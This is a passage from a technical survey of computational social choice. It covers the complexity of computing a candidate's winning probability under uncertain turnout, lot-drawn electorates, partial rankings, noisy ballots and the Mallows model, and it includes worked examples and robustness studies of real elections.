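The construction also works for (3, 1, …, 1, 0) if the certain votes put each *y* two points behind *c* instead of one. The two rules differ when the question is only whether *c* can win. In *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014) studied an organiser who may add a limited number of voters to an election. Deciding whether the organiser can make a candidate win this way takes polynomial time under (2, 1, …, 1, 0) but is NP-complete under (3, 1, …, 1, 0).

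### When voters do not decide independently

Bad weather or a dull campaign can keep many people at home at once, which a model with independent voters cannot express. Wojtas and Faliszewski (2012), in *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections*, allow for this by starting with the number of voters. Some people are certain to vote. For the rest, *P*(*i*) is the probability that exactly *i* of them take part, and every group of *i* is equally likely. If *Q*(*i*) is *c*'s probability of winning with *i* randomly chosen extra voters, then

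Pr[*c* wins] = *P*(0)*Q*(0) + *P*(1)*Q*(1) + *P*(2)*Q*(2) + …

Suppose A has two certain votes and B has one, and three more people might vote, one for A and two for B. A's probability of winning outright is 1 if none of them votes, 1/3 if one does, 2/3 if two do and 0 if all three do. If these turnouts have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, A wins outright with probability 0.1 + 0.067 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.367.

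Computing *Q*(*i*) means counting the groups of *i* voters that make *c* win. This is the counting version of control by adding voters, a problem in which an organiser tries to get a candidate elected by bringing in more voters. Wojtas and Faliszewski were the first to study the counting version. It can be solved in polynomial time for plurality and is #P-complete for *k*-approval with *k* ≥ 2, approval voting, Condorcet and Maximin.

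Plurality needs a slightly different algorithm because the scores are not independent once the number of voters is fixed. Wojtas and Faliszewski add one candidate at a time, as in the earlier method for voters who all have the same probabilities. If a candidate has *k* supporters who may or may not vote, there are C(*k*, *s*) ways for exactly *s* of them to vote.

The model treats the undecided voters as interchangeable, so it can't make some of them more likely to vote than others. Wojtas and Faliszewski left the case where each voter has their own probability for future work, and Imber and Kimelfeld later gave the results for independent voters.

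A fast method for independent voters would also solve the counting problem. Give all *n* undecided voters the same turnout probability *p*, and let *N*ᵢ be the number of groups of *i* voters that make *c* win. Then *c*'s probability of winning, divided by (1 − *p*)^*n*, is

*N*₀ + *N*₁*t* + *N*₂*t*² + … + *N*ₙ*t*^*n*, where *t* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

Evaluating this polynomial at *n* + 1 different values of *t* is enough to find all its coefficients, so hardness results for fixed numbers of voters carry over to independent turnout. This implies, for example, that approval voting is #P-hard in the uncertain-turnout model, although Imber and Kimelfeld do not discuss it.

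### Electorates drawn by lot

In some elections, a random draw determines who may vote. Venice used such a system to choose its Doge from 1268 to 1797, as Walsh and Xia describe in *Venetian Elections and Lot-based Voting Rules*. The process began with a random draw of voters, followed by eight rounds of adding and removing voters before a final approval vote. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, draws ten people from about 100 volunteers to form the committee that nominates its chair. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible committees.

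*Lot-based Voting Rules* (Walsh and Xia, 2012) studies a simpler version in which a lottery picks *k* voters and an ordinary rule then decides the winner. This is Wojtas and Faliszewski's model with turnout fixed at *k*.

Suppose a lottery picks three of the nine voters from this report's first example, where four rank A > C > B, three rank B > C > A and two rank C > B > A. Of the 84 possible groups, A has at least two plurality votes in 34, B in 19 and C in 7. The other 24 groups contain one supporter of each candidate, so they tie. If a random draw settles these ties, A wins with probability 42/84 = 0.5, B with 0.32 and C with 0.18.

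C beats both rivals head to head in the full electorate, but is the Condorcet winner in only 31 of the 84 groups, while A is the Condorcet winner in 34. Walsh and Xia point out that adding a lottery can in this way stop a rule from always electing the Condorcet winner.

With equal weights, Wojtas and Faliszewski's algorithm makes evaluation after a lottery polynomial for plurality, but the same problem is #P-complete for Borda. Walsh and Xia conjecture that evaluation is NP-hard for plurality, but their own corollary gives a polynomial method. For Copeland and Maximin, even the chance question is NP-hard. The polynomial argument above then implies that exact evaluation is also NP-hard for Copeland when voters turn out independently.

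Walsh and Xia hoped that this difficulty would discourage strategic voting. A single voter can quickly find the best insincere Borda ballot when there is no lottery, but adding one makes it NP-hard to decide whether any ballot improves a candidate's chances. Under plurality, adding a lottery does not make this decision hard.

As in elections without a lottery, unequal weights can make even two candidates hard, which Walsh and Xia show for approval voting.

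### When the doubt is about who will stand

Wojtas and Faliszewski also consider elections in which the voters are certain but some candidates may withdraw or enter late. This changes which rules are easy:

| Rule | Uncertain voters | Uncertain candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| *k*-approval, *k* ≥ 2 | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Approval | #P-complete | Polynomial |
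| Condorcet | #P-complete | Polynomial |
| Maximin | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Plurality becomes hard because a candidate's votes go to other candidates when that candidate withdraws. In the election with nine voters, A wins if both B and C stand, with four votes to B's three and C's two. If either B or C withdraws, the other beats A by 5–4. So A wins only if both rivals stand or neither does. With many candidates, the effect of one withdrawal can depend on which other candidates withdraw.

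Under approval voting, the number of people who approve a candidate doesn't depend on who else stands, and neither does the result of a head-to-head contest between two candidates. So whether approvals or head-to-head contests decide the winner, *c* wins outright exactly when every rival who would beat or tie with *c* stays out. If there are two such rivals, who stand independently with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, *c* wins with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

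Under maximin, we can decide in polynomial time whether removing some candidates would make *c* win, but counting the ways to do so is #P-complete. Wojtas and Faliszewski prove this by reducing from counting perfect matchings.

### When the candidates lie on a line

Many of these hard cases become easy if preferences are single-peaked along a fixed left-to-right order of the candidates. In the longer version of *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (2018), Wojtas, Magiera and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for plurality, *k*-approval with fixed *k*, Condorcet and Maximin, whether the uncertainty is about voters or candidates. They give no result for approval voting with uncertain voters.

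For the Condorcet rule, the algorithm needs only three counts of participating voters: *L*, those whose favourite is to the left of *c*; *R*, those whose favourite is to the right; and *M*, those whose favourite is *c*. By the median voter theorem, *c* is the Condorcet winner exactly when *L* and *R* are both less than half the turnout, or equivalently, when *M* is greater than the difference between *L* and *R*.

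The same test works when voters have different turnout probabilities. Each voter belongs to only one of the three groups, so *L*, *M* and *R* are independent, and we can compute their distributions one voter at a time, as for plurality. If each group has one voter, who votes with probability 1/2, then *c* is the Condorcet winner when *c*'s supporter votes and the other two either both vote or both stay at home. This has probability 1/4.

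## What if each voter's ranking is only partly known?

A poll may ask people to compare only a few candidates, which leaves the rest of each ranking unknown. If we treat every way of completing the rankings as equally likely, a candidate's winning probability is #P-hard to compute under every positional scoring rule, even with one voter. It becomes easy to compute under some rules if each vote is either fully known or fully unknown, or if voters approve candidates instead of ranking them.

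Bachrach, Betzler and Faliszewski (2010), in *Probabilistic Possible Winner Determination*, introduced this model. They counted the completions in which a candidate wins instead of asking only whether there is one. A completion of the whole profile consists of one completion of each vote, and

Pr[*c* wins] = the number of completions in which *c* wins / the number of all completions.

This is the same as each voter independently picking one of their completions uniformly at random. As *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) explains, *c* is a possible winner exactly when its probability of winning is positive, and a necessary winner exactly when that probability is 1.

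### An example with six completions

This plurality election is based on an example in *On the Complexity of Predicting Election Outcomes and Estimating Their Robustness* (Baumeister and Hogrebe, 2023). The candidates are *a*, *b* and *c*. Voter 1 prefers both *a* and *b* to *c*, which leaves two completions. Voter 2 prefers *b* to *c*, which leaves three: *a* > *b* > *c*, *b* > *a* > *c* and *b* > *c* > *a*. Voter 3 is certain to rank *b* first.

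| First choices of voters 1, 2, 3 | Completions | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *a*, *b* | 1 | *a* |
| *a*, *b*, *b* | 2 | *b* |
| *b*, *a*, *b* | 1 | *b* |
| *b*, *b*, *b* | 2 | *b* |

So *a* wins in one of the six completions, with probability 1/6. Voter 2 ranks *b* first with probability 2/3 and *a* first with probability 1/3, even though the data doesn't compare *a* with *b* for this voter. This is because the known preference for *b* over *c* rules out one of the two rankings with *a* first, but neither of the two with *b* first.

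### Counting the completions of one ranking

Even the denominator of the formula can be hard to compute. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the completions of a single partial ranking, called its linear extensions, is #P-complete. Dittmer and Pak showed in *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* (2018) that the problem stays #P-complete when the known preferences never form a chain of three, such as *x* > *y* > *z*. The candidates can then be split into an upper and a lower group, with each known preference placing an upper candidate above a lower one.

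*Hardness of Counting Orderings* (Arenas, Schild and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives a new proof of this result that doesn't rely on Brightwell and Winkler's. It starts from the problem of counting exact covers, which also appeared in the hardness proofs for uncertain turnout. The paper's general technique adds *q* copies of some extra elements and expresses the count, suitably scaled, as a ratio of two polynomials in *q*. Knowing the count for polynomially many values of *q* is enough to find both polynomials. Taking a limit of the ratio then removes the effects of the extra elements and leaves the number of solutions.

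The standard way to count completions is to take each candidate who could come last, count the completions for the remaining candidates, and add the results. If we store the count for every set of candidates that can arise, this takes about 2^*m* steps for *m* candidates, ignoring polynomial factors. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than $2^n$* (Oka, 2026) reduces this to about 1.791^*m*, answering a question Mikko Koivisto posed in 2013. For 30 candidates, the exponential factor falls from about 1.1 billion to 39 million. For 100 candidates, the new factor is still about 2 × 10²⁵.

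### Why one voter is enough

Bachrach and colleagues first used this result to show that counting winning completions is hard under plurality, even with a single partial vote. They take any partial ranking and add a candidate *p* whom the voter prefers to everyone else. Then *p* wins in every completion, so the number of winning completions equals the total number of completions. They call this proof unsatisfying because the probability that *p* wins is always 1, even though the count is hard to compute.

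Baumeister and Hogrebe proved that the probability itself is #P-hard with one voter, under every positional scoring rule, when tied candidates count as winners. Under plurality, the only voter's first choice wins. The probability that *x* wins is therefore

the number of completions with *x* removed / the number of completions with *x* included,

because once *x* is in first place, the other candidates can take any order that agrees with the known preferences. If we could compute such probabilities quickly, we could remove the candidates one at a time and recover the number of completions.

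Suppose a voter prefers *w* to *y*, *x* to *y* and *x* to *z*, and we know nothing else. We first choose any completion, such as *x* > *w* > *y* > *z*, and remove the candidates in that order:

1. With all four candidates, *x* comes first with probability 3/5.
2. Without *x*, *w* comes first with probability 2/3.
3. With only *y* and *z* left, *y* comes first with probability 1/2.

Multiplying the inverses gives 5/3 × 3/2 × 2 = 5, the number of completions of the original partial ranking. With *t* candidates, *t* − 1 probabilities are enough.

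For other scoring rules, Baumeister and Hogrebe surround the partly ordered candidates with extra candidates whose positions are certain. They choose these positions so that either only the first candidate in the partly ordered group gets the maximum number of points, or all but the last do. In the second case, they use the probability that *x* loses instead of the probability that *x* wins. The simple version for plurality also works for STV, Copeland and Maximin, because when there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins under each of these rules.

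If a candidate must win outright, the number of voters needed for hardness depends on the rule. One voter is still enough under plurality and Borda. Under 2-approval, a lone voter's top two candidates always tie, so nobody wins outright, but the problem is #P-hard with two voters. Under veto, the problem is easy for any fixed number of voters. If there are at least two more candidates than voters, at least two candidates have no last places and tie for first, so nobody wins outright. Otherwise the number of candidates is small too.

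The problem is easy under all the common rules when the number of candidates is small and fixed. Each voter's partial ranking then has at most *m*! completions (24 for four candidates), so we can list them all and use the voter-by-voter table from the explicit model.

### One open pair in each vote

Computing a candidate's probability of winning can be hard even when each vote has few completions. Bachrach and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard under plurality and veto even if each vote leaves at most one pair of candidates unordered. Each vote then has at most two completions, so the total number of completions is simply a power of 2.

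Their proof counts perfect matchings, as in the explicit model, but it represents each link of the graph by a separate voter. Take a bipartite graph with points *x*₁, …, *x*ᵣ and *y*₁, …, *y*ᵣ. Let *d*ᵢ be the number of links at *x*ᵢ, and let *D* be the largest of these numbers, which must be at least 2. The candidates are the points and *p*. The votes are:

- *D* certain votes for *p*
- *D* − *d*ᵢ certain votes for each *x*ᵢ
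- *D* − 2 certain votes for each *y*ⱼ
- for each link between *x*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ, one vote that has these two candidates in the top two places, in unknown order

For *p* to win outright, every rival must have at most *D* − 1 first places. If *x*ᵢ came first in all its open votes, it would have exactly *D*, so it must lose at least one of them to a *y*. Each *y* can afford to win only one. There are as many *x*'s as *y*'s, so each *x* loses exactly one open vote and each *y* wins exactly one. The links of those votes form a perfect matching, and

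Pr[*p* wins outright] = the number of perfect matchings / 2^(number of links).

In the earlier graph with six links and two perfect matchings, *D* is 3. The certain votes are three for *p*, one for *x*₁, none for *x*₂, two for *x*₃ and one for each *y*. The six open votes bring the total to 15, and *p* wins outright in 2 of the 64 completions.

For veto, the open pair occupies the last two places instead. The certain votes can set the starting totals so that *p* wins outright only if the open votes put each *y* last at least once and each *x* avoids last place in at most one of the open votes whose pair includes it. This again forces a perfect matching.

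Counting makes the clearest difference for plurality and veto. *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections* (Betzler and Dorn, 2009) showed that deciding whether any completion elects a given candidate takes polynomial time under these two rules but is NP-complete for nearly all other scoring rules.

Each vote in this election has at most two completions, so we can also write the election in the explicit model, giving each completion probability 1/2 when a vote has two. Baumeister and Hogrebe extend this proof to show hardness for every scoring rule in the explicit model. They set the candidates' starting scores with blocks of rotated rankings, a technique from Betzler and Dorn.

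### Votes that are fully known or wholly unknown

If some voters have given full rankings and the others none, the count takes polynomial time under several rules. Bachrach and colleagues studied this case as the problem of counting the ways a coalition can manipulate an election. They gave algorithms for plurality, veto, *k*-approval and *k*-veto with fixed *k*, the rule (2, 1, …, 1, 0), plurality with runoff, and the cup rule with a known schedule.

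Under plurality, a voter we know nothing about is equally likely to put any candidate first, so all the unknown votes have the same distribution. Suppose we add two unknown votes to the earlier nine-voter election, where A has four first places, B has three and C has two. Their first choices form nine equally likely pairs. A wins outright in five, B in one, and the other three are ties.

For *k*-approval, the algorithm adds one candidate at a time and sets how many unknown ballots have that candidate in each scoring place. It tracks how many ballots have each combination of free places, because counting the free ballots for each place separately could let it put the same candidate both first and second on one ballot. For *k* = 2, it counts the ballots with both places free, only the first free, only the second free, and neither free. In general it needs 2^*k* counts, so *n* unknown ballots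 give fewer than (*n*+1)^(2^*k*) situations. This is polynomial for fixed *k*, but the exponent is already 32 for *k* = 5.

If only one vote is wholly unknown, it is easy under every scoring rule to count the rankings that make a candidate win. Suppose four known votes in a Borda election give *a* seven points, *p* and *b* six each, and *c* five. If the fifth voter ranks *p* first, *p* finishes with nine. Either *b* or *c* can then come second, but *a* cannot, because *a* would also finish with nine. The remaining two candidates can come third and fourth in either order, so *p* wins outright in 2 × 2 = 4 rankings. If the fifth voter ranks *p* second or lower, the candidate ranked first finishes with at least as many points as *p*. So *p* wins outright with probability 4/24 = 1/6.

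The method works because a candidate who is harmless in one position is also harmless in any lower position. We can therefore fill the vote from the top, multiplying at each position by the number of candidates who are harmless there and not yet placed. If we knew only part of the vote, this multiplication would no longer work because some choices would depend on others, so the calculation can be harder than when we know nothing about the vote.

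These algorithms do not cover all rules. Even deciding whether a candidate can win is NP-hard under Copeland and Maximin when several votes are unknown, and under STV when only one is. Bachrach and colleagues left open the counting problem for Borda with several unknown votes.

### Approvals instead of rankings

In an approval election, a partly known ballot has some entries left blank. If voters may approve any number of candidates, each blank is equally likely to be a yes or a no, independently of the others. Each entry concerns only one candidate, so the candidates' scores are also independent, and we can multiply probabilities as for plurality with uncertain turnout. If a candidate has *u* blanks, there are C(*u*, *i*) ways for exactly *i* of them to be approvals.

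Suppose there are three voters. Candidate *a* has two certain approvals and one blank, *b* has one approval and two blanks, and *c* has three blanks. There are 2⁶ = 64 completions:

- If *a* gets two approvals, *b* stays level or behind in 3 of 4 cases and *c* in 7 of 8, which gives 3 × 7 = 21 completions.
- If *a* gets three approvals, nobody can overtake *a*, which gives 4 × 8 = 32 completions.

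So *a* wins or ties with probability 53/64, or about 0.83.

If every voter must approve exactly *k* candidates, the blanks on a ballot are no longer independent, and the problem is #P-hard for every fixed *k*. The case *k* = 1 follows from the election with one open pair in each vote. Each open vote becomes a ballot with two blanks, one of which must be an approval, and the winning completions still correspond to perfect matchings.

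Baumeister and Hogrebe compared the three kinds of data:

| Incomplete data | Any number of voters | Fixed number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings, under any positional scoring rule | #P-hard | #P-hard, even for one voter if ties count as wins |
| Ballots with exactly *k* approvals, *k* fixed | #P-hard | Polynomial |
| Ballots with any number of approvals | Polynomial | Polynomial |

The first two rows can describe the same voting rule. Under *k*-approval, only the names in the top *k* places matter, so a complete ranking has the same effect as a complete ballot with *k* approvals. But a partial ranking can express probabilities that a ballot with blanks can't. A single-choice ballot that leaves *u* candidates blank gives each of them probability 1/*u* of being the choice. A partial ranking can give candidates very different probabilities of coming first, as with voter 2 in the first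 example, who ranks *b* first with probability 2/3 and *a* first with probability 1/3. With many candidates, computing these probabilities from a partial ranking is #P-hard, which is why the problem is hard even with one voter.

### Are all completions equally likely?

Bachrach and colleagues defend the assumption as the best guess when we have no other information. They describe it as a variant of impartial culture, the standard assumption in voting theory that every ranking is equally likely. Hogrebe adds that there may be no alternative when data is missing, but that known patterns or biases are a reason to use other probabilities.

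The assumption can give misleading results when we have other information. In the nine-voter election with two unknown votes, it gives A a 5/9 chance (0.56) of winning outright. If each unknown vote instead goes to A, B or C with probability 4/9, 3/9 or 2/9, matching the shares of the nine known votes, A's chance rises to 56/81 (0.69). The second calculation is no harder, since the unknown votes still share one distribution.

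The result also depends on how we record what we know. Suppose a voter writes down *x*, *y* and *z*, in that order, in an election with ten candidates. If we record only that *x* > *y* > *z*, then *x* comes first in 3/10 of the completions. But if the voter was naming their top three, *x* comes first in every completion.

A learned distribution can also make use of partial rankings. *Most Expected Winner* (Ping and Stoyanovich, 2023) separates the process that generates a voter's ranking from the process that reveals part of it. One can start with a probability model of the voter, such as the Mallows model, discard the rankings that contradict the known preferences, and rescale the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1. Suppose past votes suggest that voter 2 in the first example ranks *a* > *b* > *c* with probability 0.5, *b* > *a* > *c* with 0.2 and *b* > *c* > *a* with 0.1. The other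 three rankings, which total 0.2, contradict the known preference for *b* over *c*. After rescaling, voter 2 ranks *a* first with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 instead of 1/3, and *a*'s chance of winning rises from 1/6 to 0.31.

Bachrach and colleagues point out that we may see only the candidates' total scores from the completed votes, which is enough for their algorithms but may not be enough to learn a distribution over rankings. They end their paper by asking how to obtain reasonable distributions.

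## How likely is a winner to survive random errors in the ballots?

Even a complete set of ballots may contain mistakes, because voters mix up candidates, scanners misread marks, and officials enter wrong numbers. If we treat the true ballots as random, with a distribution centred on the recorded ones, the declared winner's probability of winning measures how secure the result is. Hogrebe calls this probabilistic robustness. It is easy to compute for approval voting but #P-hard for the common scoring rules, so researchers who study real elections estimate it by sampling.

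### The Mallows model

The Mallows model makes small errors more likely than large ones. The swap distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they order differently, which is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. For a recorded profile of *n* rankings and a number φ between 0 and 1, called the dispersion, the probability of a profile *R* is

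Pr[*R*] = φ^*d* / *Z*^*n*, where *Z* = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(*m*−1)).

Here *d* is the swap distance between *R* and the recorded profile, summed over all voters. The recorded ballots are almost certainly right when φ is close to 0, and all rankings become equally likely as φ approaches 1.

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities for each voter add up to 1. It is a product because we can build any ranking by inserting the candidates one at a time in their recorded order. The *j*-th candidate can go below all the earlier ones or above 1, 2, …, *j*−1 of them, and each earlier candidate that ends up below it multiplies the ranking's probability by φ.

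For three candidates and φ = 1/2, *Z* is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. If the recorded ranking is *a* > *b* > *c*, it is correct with probability 1/2.625 = 0.381. The two rankings one adjacent swap away have probability 0.190 each, the two rankings two swaps away have 0.095 each, and the reverse ranking has 0.048. So *a* is the voter's true favourite with probability 0.571, *b* with 0.286 and *c* with 0.143. In general, each step down the recorded ranking multiplies a candidate's probability of being the true favourite by φ.

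For approval ballots, Baumeister and Hogrebe replace the swap distance with the number of entries that differ. The constant is then (1 + φ)^*m*, so each entry is independently wrong with probability φ/(1 + φ).

If every ballot must contain exactly one approval, an error removes one approval and adds another, so it changes two entries and costs a factor of φ². An example in *On the Complexity of Predicting Election Outcomes and Estimating Their Robustness* has two candidates and three such ballots, two for *a* and one for *b*, with φ = 1/2. A wrong ballot has weight 1/4 and a correct one has weight 1, so *Z* = 1.25. The loser *b* is the true winner in four cases:

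| Wrong ballots | Cases | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| One of *a*'s two ballots | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both of *a*'s ballots | 1 | 0.0625 |
| All three ballots | 1 | 0.0156 |

The weights add up to 0.578. Dividing by 1.25³ = 1.953 gives *b* a probability of 0.296.

### Which rules stay easy

When voters may approve any number of candidates, the evaluation problem is easy because the candidates' scores are independent, as they are with blank entries. A candidate's true score is the number of recorded approvals that are correct plus the number of approvals missing from the record, and both numbers are binomial. *Social Welfare Maximization in Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same independence to compute the probability that a given committee contains the candidates with the most approvals.

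Errors in a ranking lack this independence, because a candidate can only move up if another moves down. Baumeister and Hogrebe obtained these results:

| Ballots and rule | Any number of voters | Fixed number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of approvals | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Exactly *k* approvals | Left open | Polynomial |
| Rankings, under *k*-approval, *k*-veto or (2, 1, …, 1, 0) | #P-hard | Polynomial |
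| Rankings, under Borda | #P-hard | Polynomial for one voter, otherwise left open |

All the cases can be solved in polynomial time when the number of candidates is fixed. Having only a few voters probably doesn't make the problem tractable for Borda. Baumeister and Hogrebe proved that it is #P-hard with only 13 voters under a similar rule, which gives *k*, *k*−1, …, 1 points to the top *k* candidates and lets *k* grow with the number of candidates.

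The other open case has a fast method when *k* = 1. A vote stays with the recorded choice with weight 1 and moves to each other candidate with weight φ². Equivalently, the voter either keeps the recorded choice, with weight 1 − φ², or picks any of the *m* candidates at random, with weight φ² each. All the random picks share one distribution, so we can add one candidate at a time, as we did for voters with identical probabilities, tracking only how many votes so far were kept and how many were random picks. This method fails for *k* ≥ 2 because the approvals that remain on one ballot link the scores of several candidates.

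It also fails for plurality with ranked ballots. A voter's recorded second choice is more likely than their recorded last choice to be their true favourite, so two voters with the same recorded favourite can have different distributions over their true favourite.

### Counting profiles by the number of swaps

Let *N*ᵣ be the number of profiles exactly *r* swaps away from the recorded one in which *c* wins. Then

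Pr[*c* wins] = (*N*₀ + *N*₁φ + *N*₂φ² + …) / *Z*^*n*.

Anyone who knows the counts can compute the probability. Baumeister and Hogrebe showed that the counts can also be recovered from the probability when φ is very small, because they then stay separate, like groups of digits in a number. In the example with three ballots, if a wrong ballot had weight 1/1000 instead of 1/4, the weights of *b*'s winning cases would add up to 0.002001001. The digit groups 002, 001 and 001 mean that *b* wins in two cases with one wrong ballot, one case with two and one case with three.

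In *On the Robustness of Winners*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020) consider all profiles exactly *r* swaps away from the original and ask in what share of them a candidate wins. The total number of these profiles is easy to compute, but counting those in which the candidate wins is #P-hard even under plurality. A fast method can decide, though, whether *r* swaps are enough to make a candidate win under plurality.

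Their proof counts the matchings with *k* links in a bipartite graph that has points *x*₁, …, *x*_*q* and *y*₁, …, *y*_*q*. The candidates are these points, *p*, *a*, *b* and some fillers. Candidate *b* has *q* + *k* first places, *a* has *q* − *k*, and everyone else has *q*. These ballots matter:

- for each *x*ᵢ, one ballot with *b* first and *x*ᵢ second
- for each link, one ballot with its *x* first and its *y* second
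- for each *y*ⱼ, one ballot with *y*ⱼ first and *a* second

The fillers come next on every ballot, so no one further down can reach first place. Exactly 3*k* swaps are allowed. For *p* to win or tie, *b* must lose *k* first places, each to a different *x*. Each of these *x* then has one first place too many and must lose one to a linked *y*, and that *y* must lose one to *a*. Each chain takes three swaps, so there are just enough swaps for *k* chains. No *x* or *y* can be in two chains, so the links used form a matching. In the earlier graph with six links and two perfect matchings, *p* wins or ties in six profiles for *k* = 1 and in two for *k* = 3.

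Boehmer and colleagues also asked whether the problem becomes manageable when one quantity is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for that quantity if its running time is at most a factor that depends only on the quantity, multiplied by a polynomial in the input size whose exponent does not depend on the quantity.

| Small quantity | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Number of voters | Tractable | Probably intractable |
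| Number of swaps | Probably intractable | Open |
| Number of candidates | Open | Open |

"Probably intractable" means that the problem is #W[1]-hard, which is the usual evidence that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists. For plurality with few voters, the algorithm tries every way to divide the voters into groups that share a favourite and counts the suitable swaps for each division by dynamic programming.

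### How much noise changes the winner

Since exact computation is hard, Boehmer and colleagues estimated the probabilities for 800 artificial elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters. They sampled 500 profiles at each distance, from 5% to 100% of the 4,500 possible swaps. They measured robustness by the 50%-winner threshold, the smallest tested distance at which the original winner wins less than half the time.

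Borda winners were usually more robust than plurality winners. The most common threshold under Borda was 0.45, while plurality thresholds were spread more evenly, with small peaks at 0.1 and 0.45. A plurality winner has the most first places to lose, and a rival with many second places can gain from single swaps.

The winner's lead was a poor predictor of how much error the result could survive. Plurality elections with a lead of 10 votes had thresholds ranging from 0.1 to 0.4, and one winner with a lead of only three votes kept a winning probability above 50% until a distance of 0.35. In another election, the candidate in seventh place became the most likely winner at a distance of about 0.1, because many voters ranked that candidate near the top.

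Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, switched to Mallows noise, which is faster to sample. They rescaled its parameter φ because the same φ reverses a larger share of candidate pairs when there are fewer candidates. With φ = 1/2, an average ballot has 30% of its pairs reversed when there are three candidates, but only 16% when there are ten. On the new scale, 0 means no errors, 1 means completely random ballots, and 0.5 means half as many reversed pairs on average as in random ballots. Random ballots have half of all pairs reversed on average, so a threshold of 0.45 in the earlier study corresponds to about 0.9 here.

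The choice of scale affects comparisons between elections with different numbers of candidates. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) generated elections around a common ranking. As the number of candidates grew, the top candidate's probability of winning stayed roughly constant when φ was fixed but fell when the value on the new scale was fixed.

The 2022 study compared five rules on artificial elections, again with 10 candidates and 100 voters. Copeland and Borda had the most robust winners, followed by Bucklin, STV and plurality. When the original ballots were completely random, the average threshold was about 0.2 for plurality and STV and about 0.4 for the other three. Plurality and STV are more fragile because they use only part of each ranking at a time, which can hide strong rivals ranked just below the top.

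Robustness is not always a merit. Suppose 52 voters rank ten candidates from *c*₁ to *c*₁₀ and 48 rank them in reverse. Under Copeland, *c*₁ loses to *c*₂ if three of the 52 voters swap those two. Under STV, the contest is between *c*₁ and *c*₁₀, and *c*₁₀ needs nine swaps on each of three ballots to win. Boehmer and colleagues argue that such a closely divided election should not have a very robust winner, so Copeland's fragility is an advantage here.

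### Real elections

The 2022 study also applied the method to real data. For Formula 1, it treated each race as a voter that ranks the drivers, and the championship's points system as the voting rule. For the political elections, it treated each constituency as a voter that ranks the parties by their local results, and the party with the most seats wins.

| Elections | Number | 50%-winner thresholds |
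|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 championships, 1981–2018 | 38 | Average 0.36; eight below 0.1 |
| Polish local councils, 2014 | 1,317, including 124 ties | Average 0.78 without the ties; 98 below 0.5 |
| UK general elections, 1974–2019 | 12 | Ten at 0.9 or above; 0.5 in October 1974; 0.07 in February 1974 |

The 2007 Formula 1 champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. Of the 357 possible single swaps in that season's results, 20 would have made him lose the title. With an average of five random swaps, he lost it in 22% of the samples. In 1994, the champion won eight of the 16 races and came second in two, but had no result in the other six. Errors could therefore hurt him much more than help him, and the runner-up soon became the more likely winner. The 2008 champion also won by one point but remained the most likely winner at every noise level up to 0.5.

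In the UK election of February 1974, Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. With an average of 12.7 swaps across the 635 constituencies, Labour lost first place in 11.7% of the samples. The Conservatives had the higher Borda score, which suggests that they were closer behind the winner in the seats they lost than Labour was in the seats it lost.

The high thresholds in the political elections are weak evidence that a winner would survive miscounted ballots. In the model, a swap of two neighbouring parties in a constituency's result is equally likely whether ten votes or 20,000 separate them. The model also never adds a party to a constituency where that party did not stand, so a party that stands everywhere against rivals that do not can remain the favourite even when the order is completely random.

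*Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023) applied the same threshold to votes in which residents choose which public projects to fund within a budget. Rules that fund the most popular projects first were more robust than rules designed for proportional representation. Some projects quickly fell to a 50% chance of funding and stayed there no matter how much noise was added.

### The margin of victory

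The margin of victory, the more familiar measure of security, is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter the result. It describes the worst case, in which every change hurts the winner, whereas random errors mostly cancel out.

Suppose *a* beats *b* by 500,500 votes to 499,500. Switching 501 ballots from *a* to *b* would reverse the result. If each ballot independently has a 1% chance of being recorded for the wrong candidate, there are about 10,000 errors, 20 times as many. But correcting them shrinks *a*'s lead from 1,000 to about 980 on average, with a standard deviation of about 200, so the probability that *b* is the true winner is less than one in a million.

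In general, the effect of independent errors grows like the square root of the number of voters, *n*. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) studies voters who randomise their ballots to protect their privacy. Under all five rules it considers, including plurality, Maximin and STV, the randomised ballots reliably produce the right winner only if the margin is at least about √*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

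Two elections with the same margin can also react very differently to noise. Boehmer and colleagues give this example of two plurality elections with 99 voters:

- In the first, 50 voters rank *a* first and *b* second, and 49 rank *b* first and *a* last.
- In the second, 50 voters rank *a* first and *b* last, and 49 rank *b* first and *a* second.

The margin is 1 in both elections. With ten candidates and φ = 0.1, the candidate recorded first on a ballot is the voter's true favourite with probability 0.9, and the candidate recorded second is the true favourite with probability 0.09. In the first election, *a* therefore has 45 first places on average and *b* has 48.6, and *a*'s probability of winning outright is about 0.19. In the second, the averages are 49.4 for *a* and 44.1 for *b*, and *a*'s probability of winning outright is about 0.85.

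The two measures also differ in which rules make them hard to compute. Computing the margin takes polynomial time for plurality and all other scoring rules, but computing the probability under Mallows noise can be #P-hard for these rules. For STV, computing the margin is NP-hard. A trivial guess approximates it within a factor of *n*, the number of voters, and Hillebrand and colleagues proved that doing noticeably better is NP-hard. *STV Audit Graphs* (2026) notes that even deciding whether changing a single ballot could change the winner is NP-hard.

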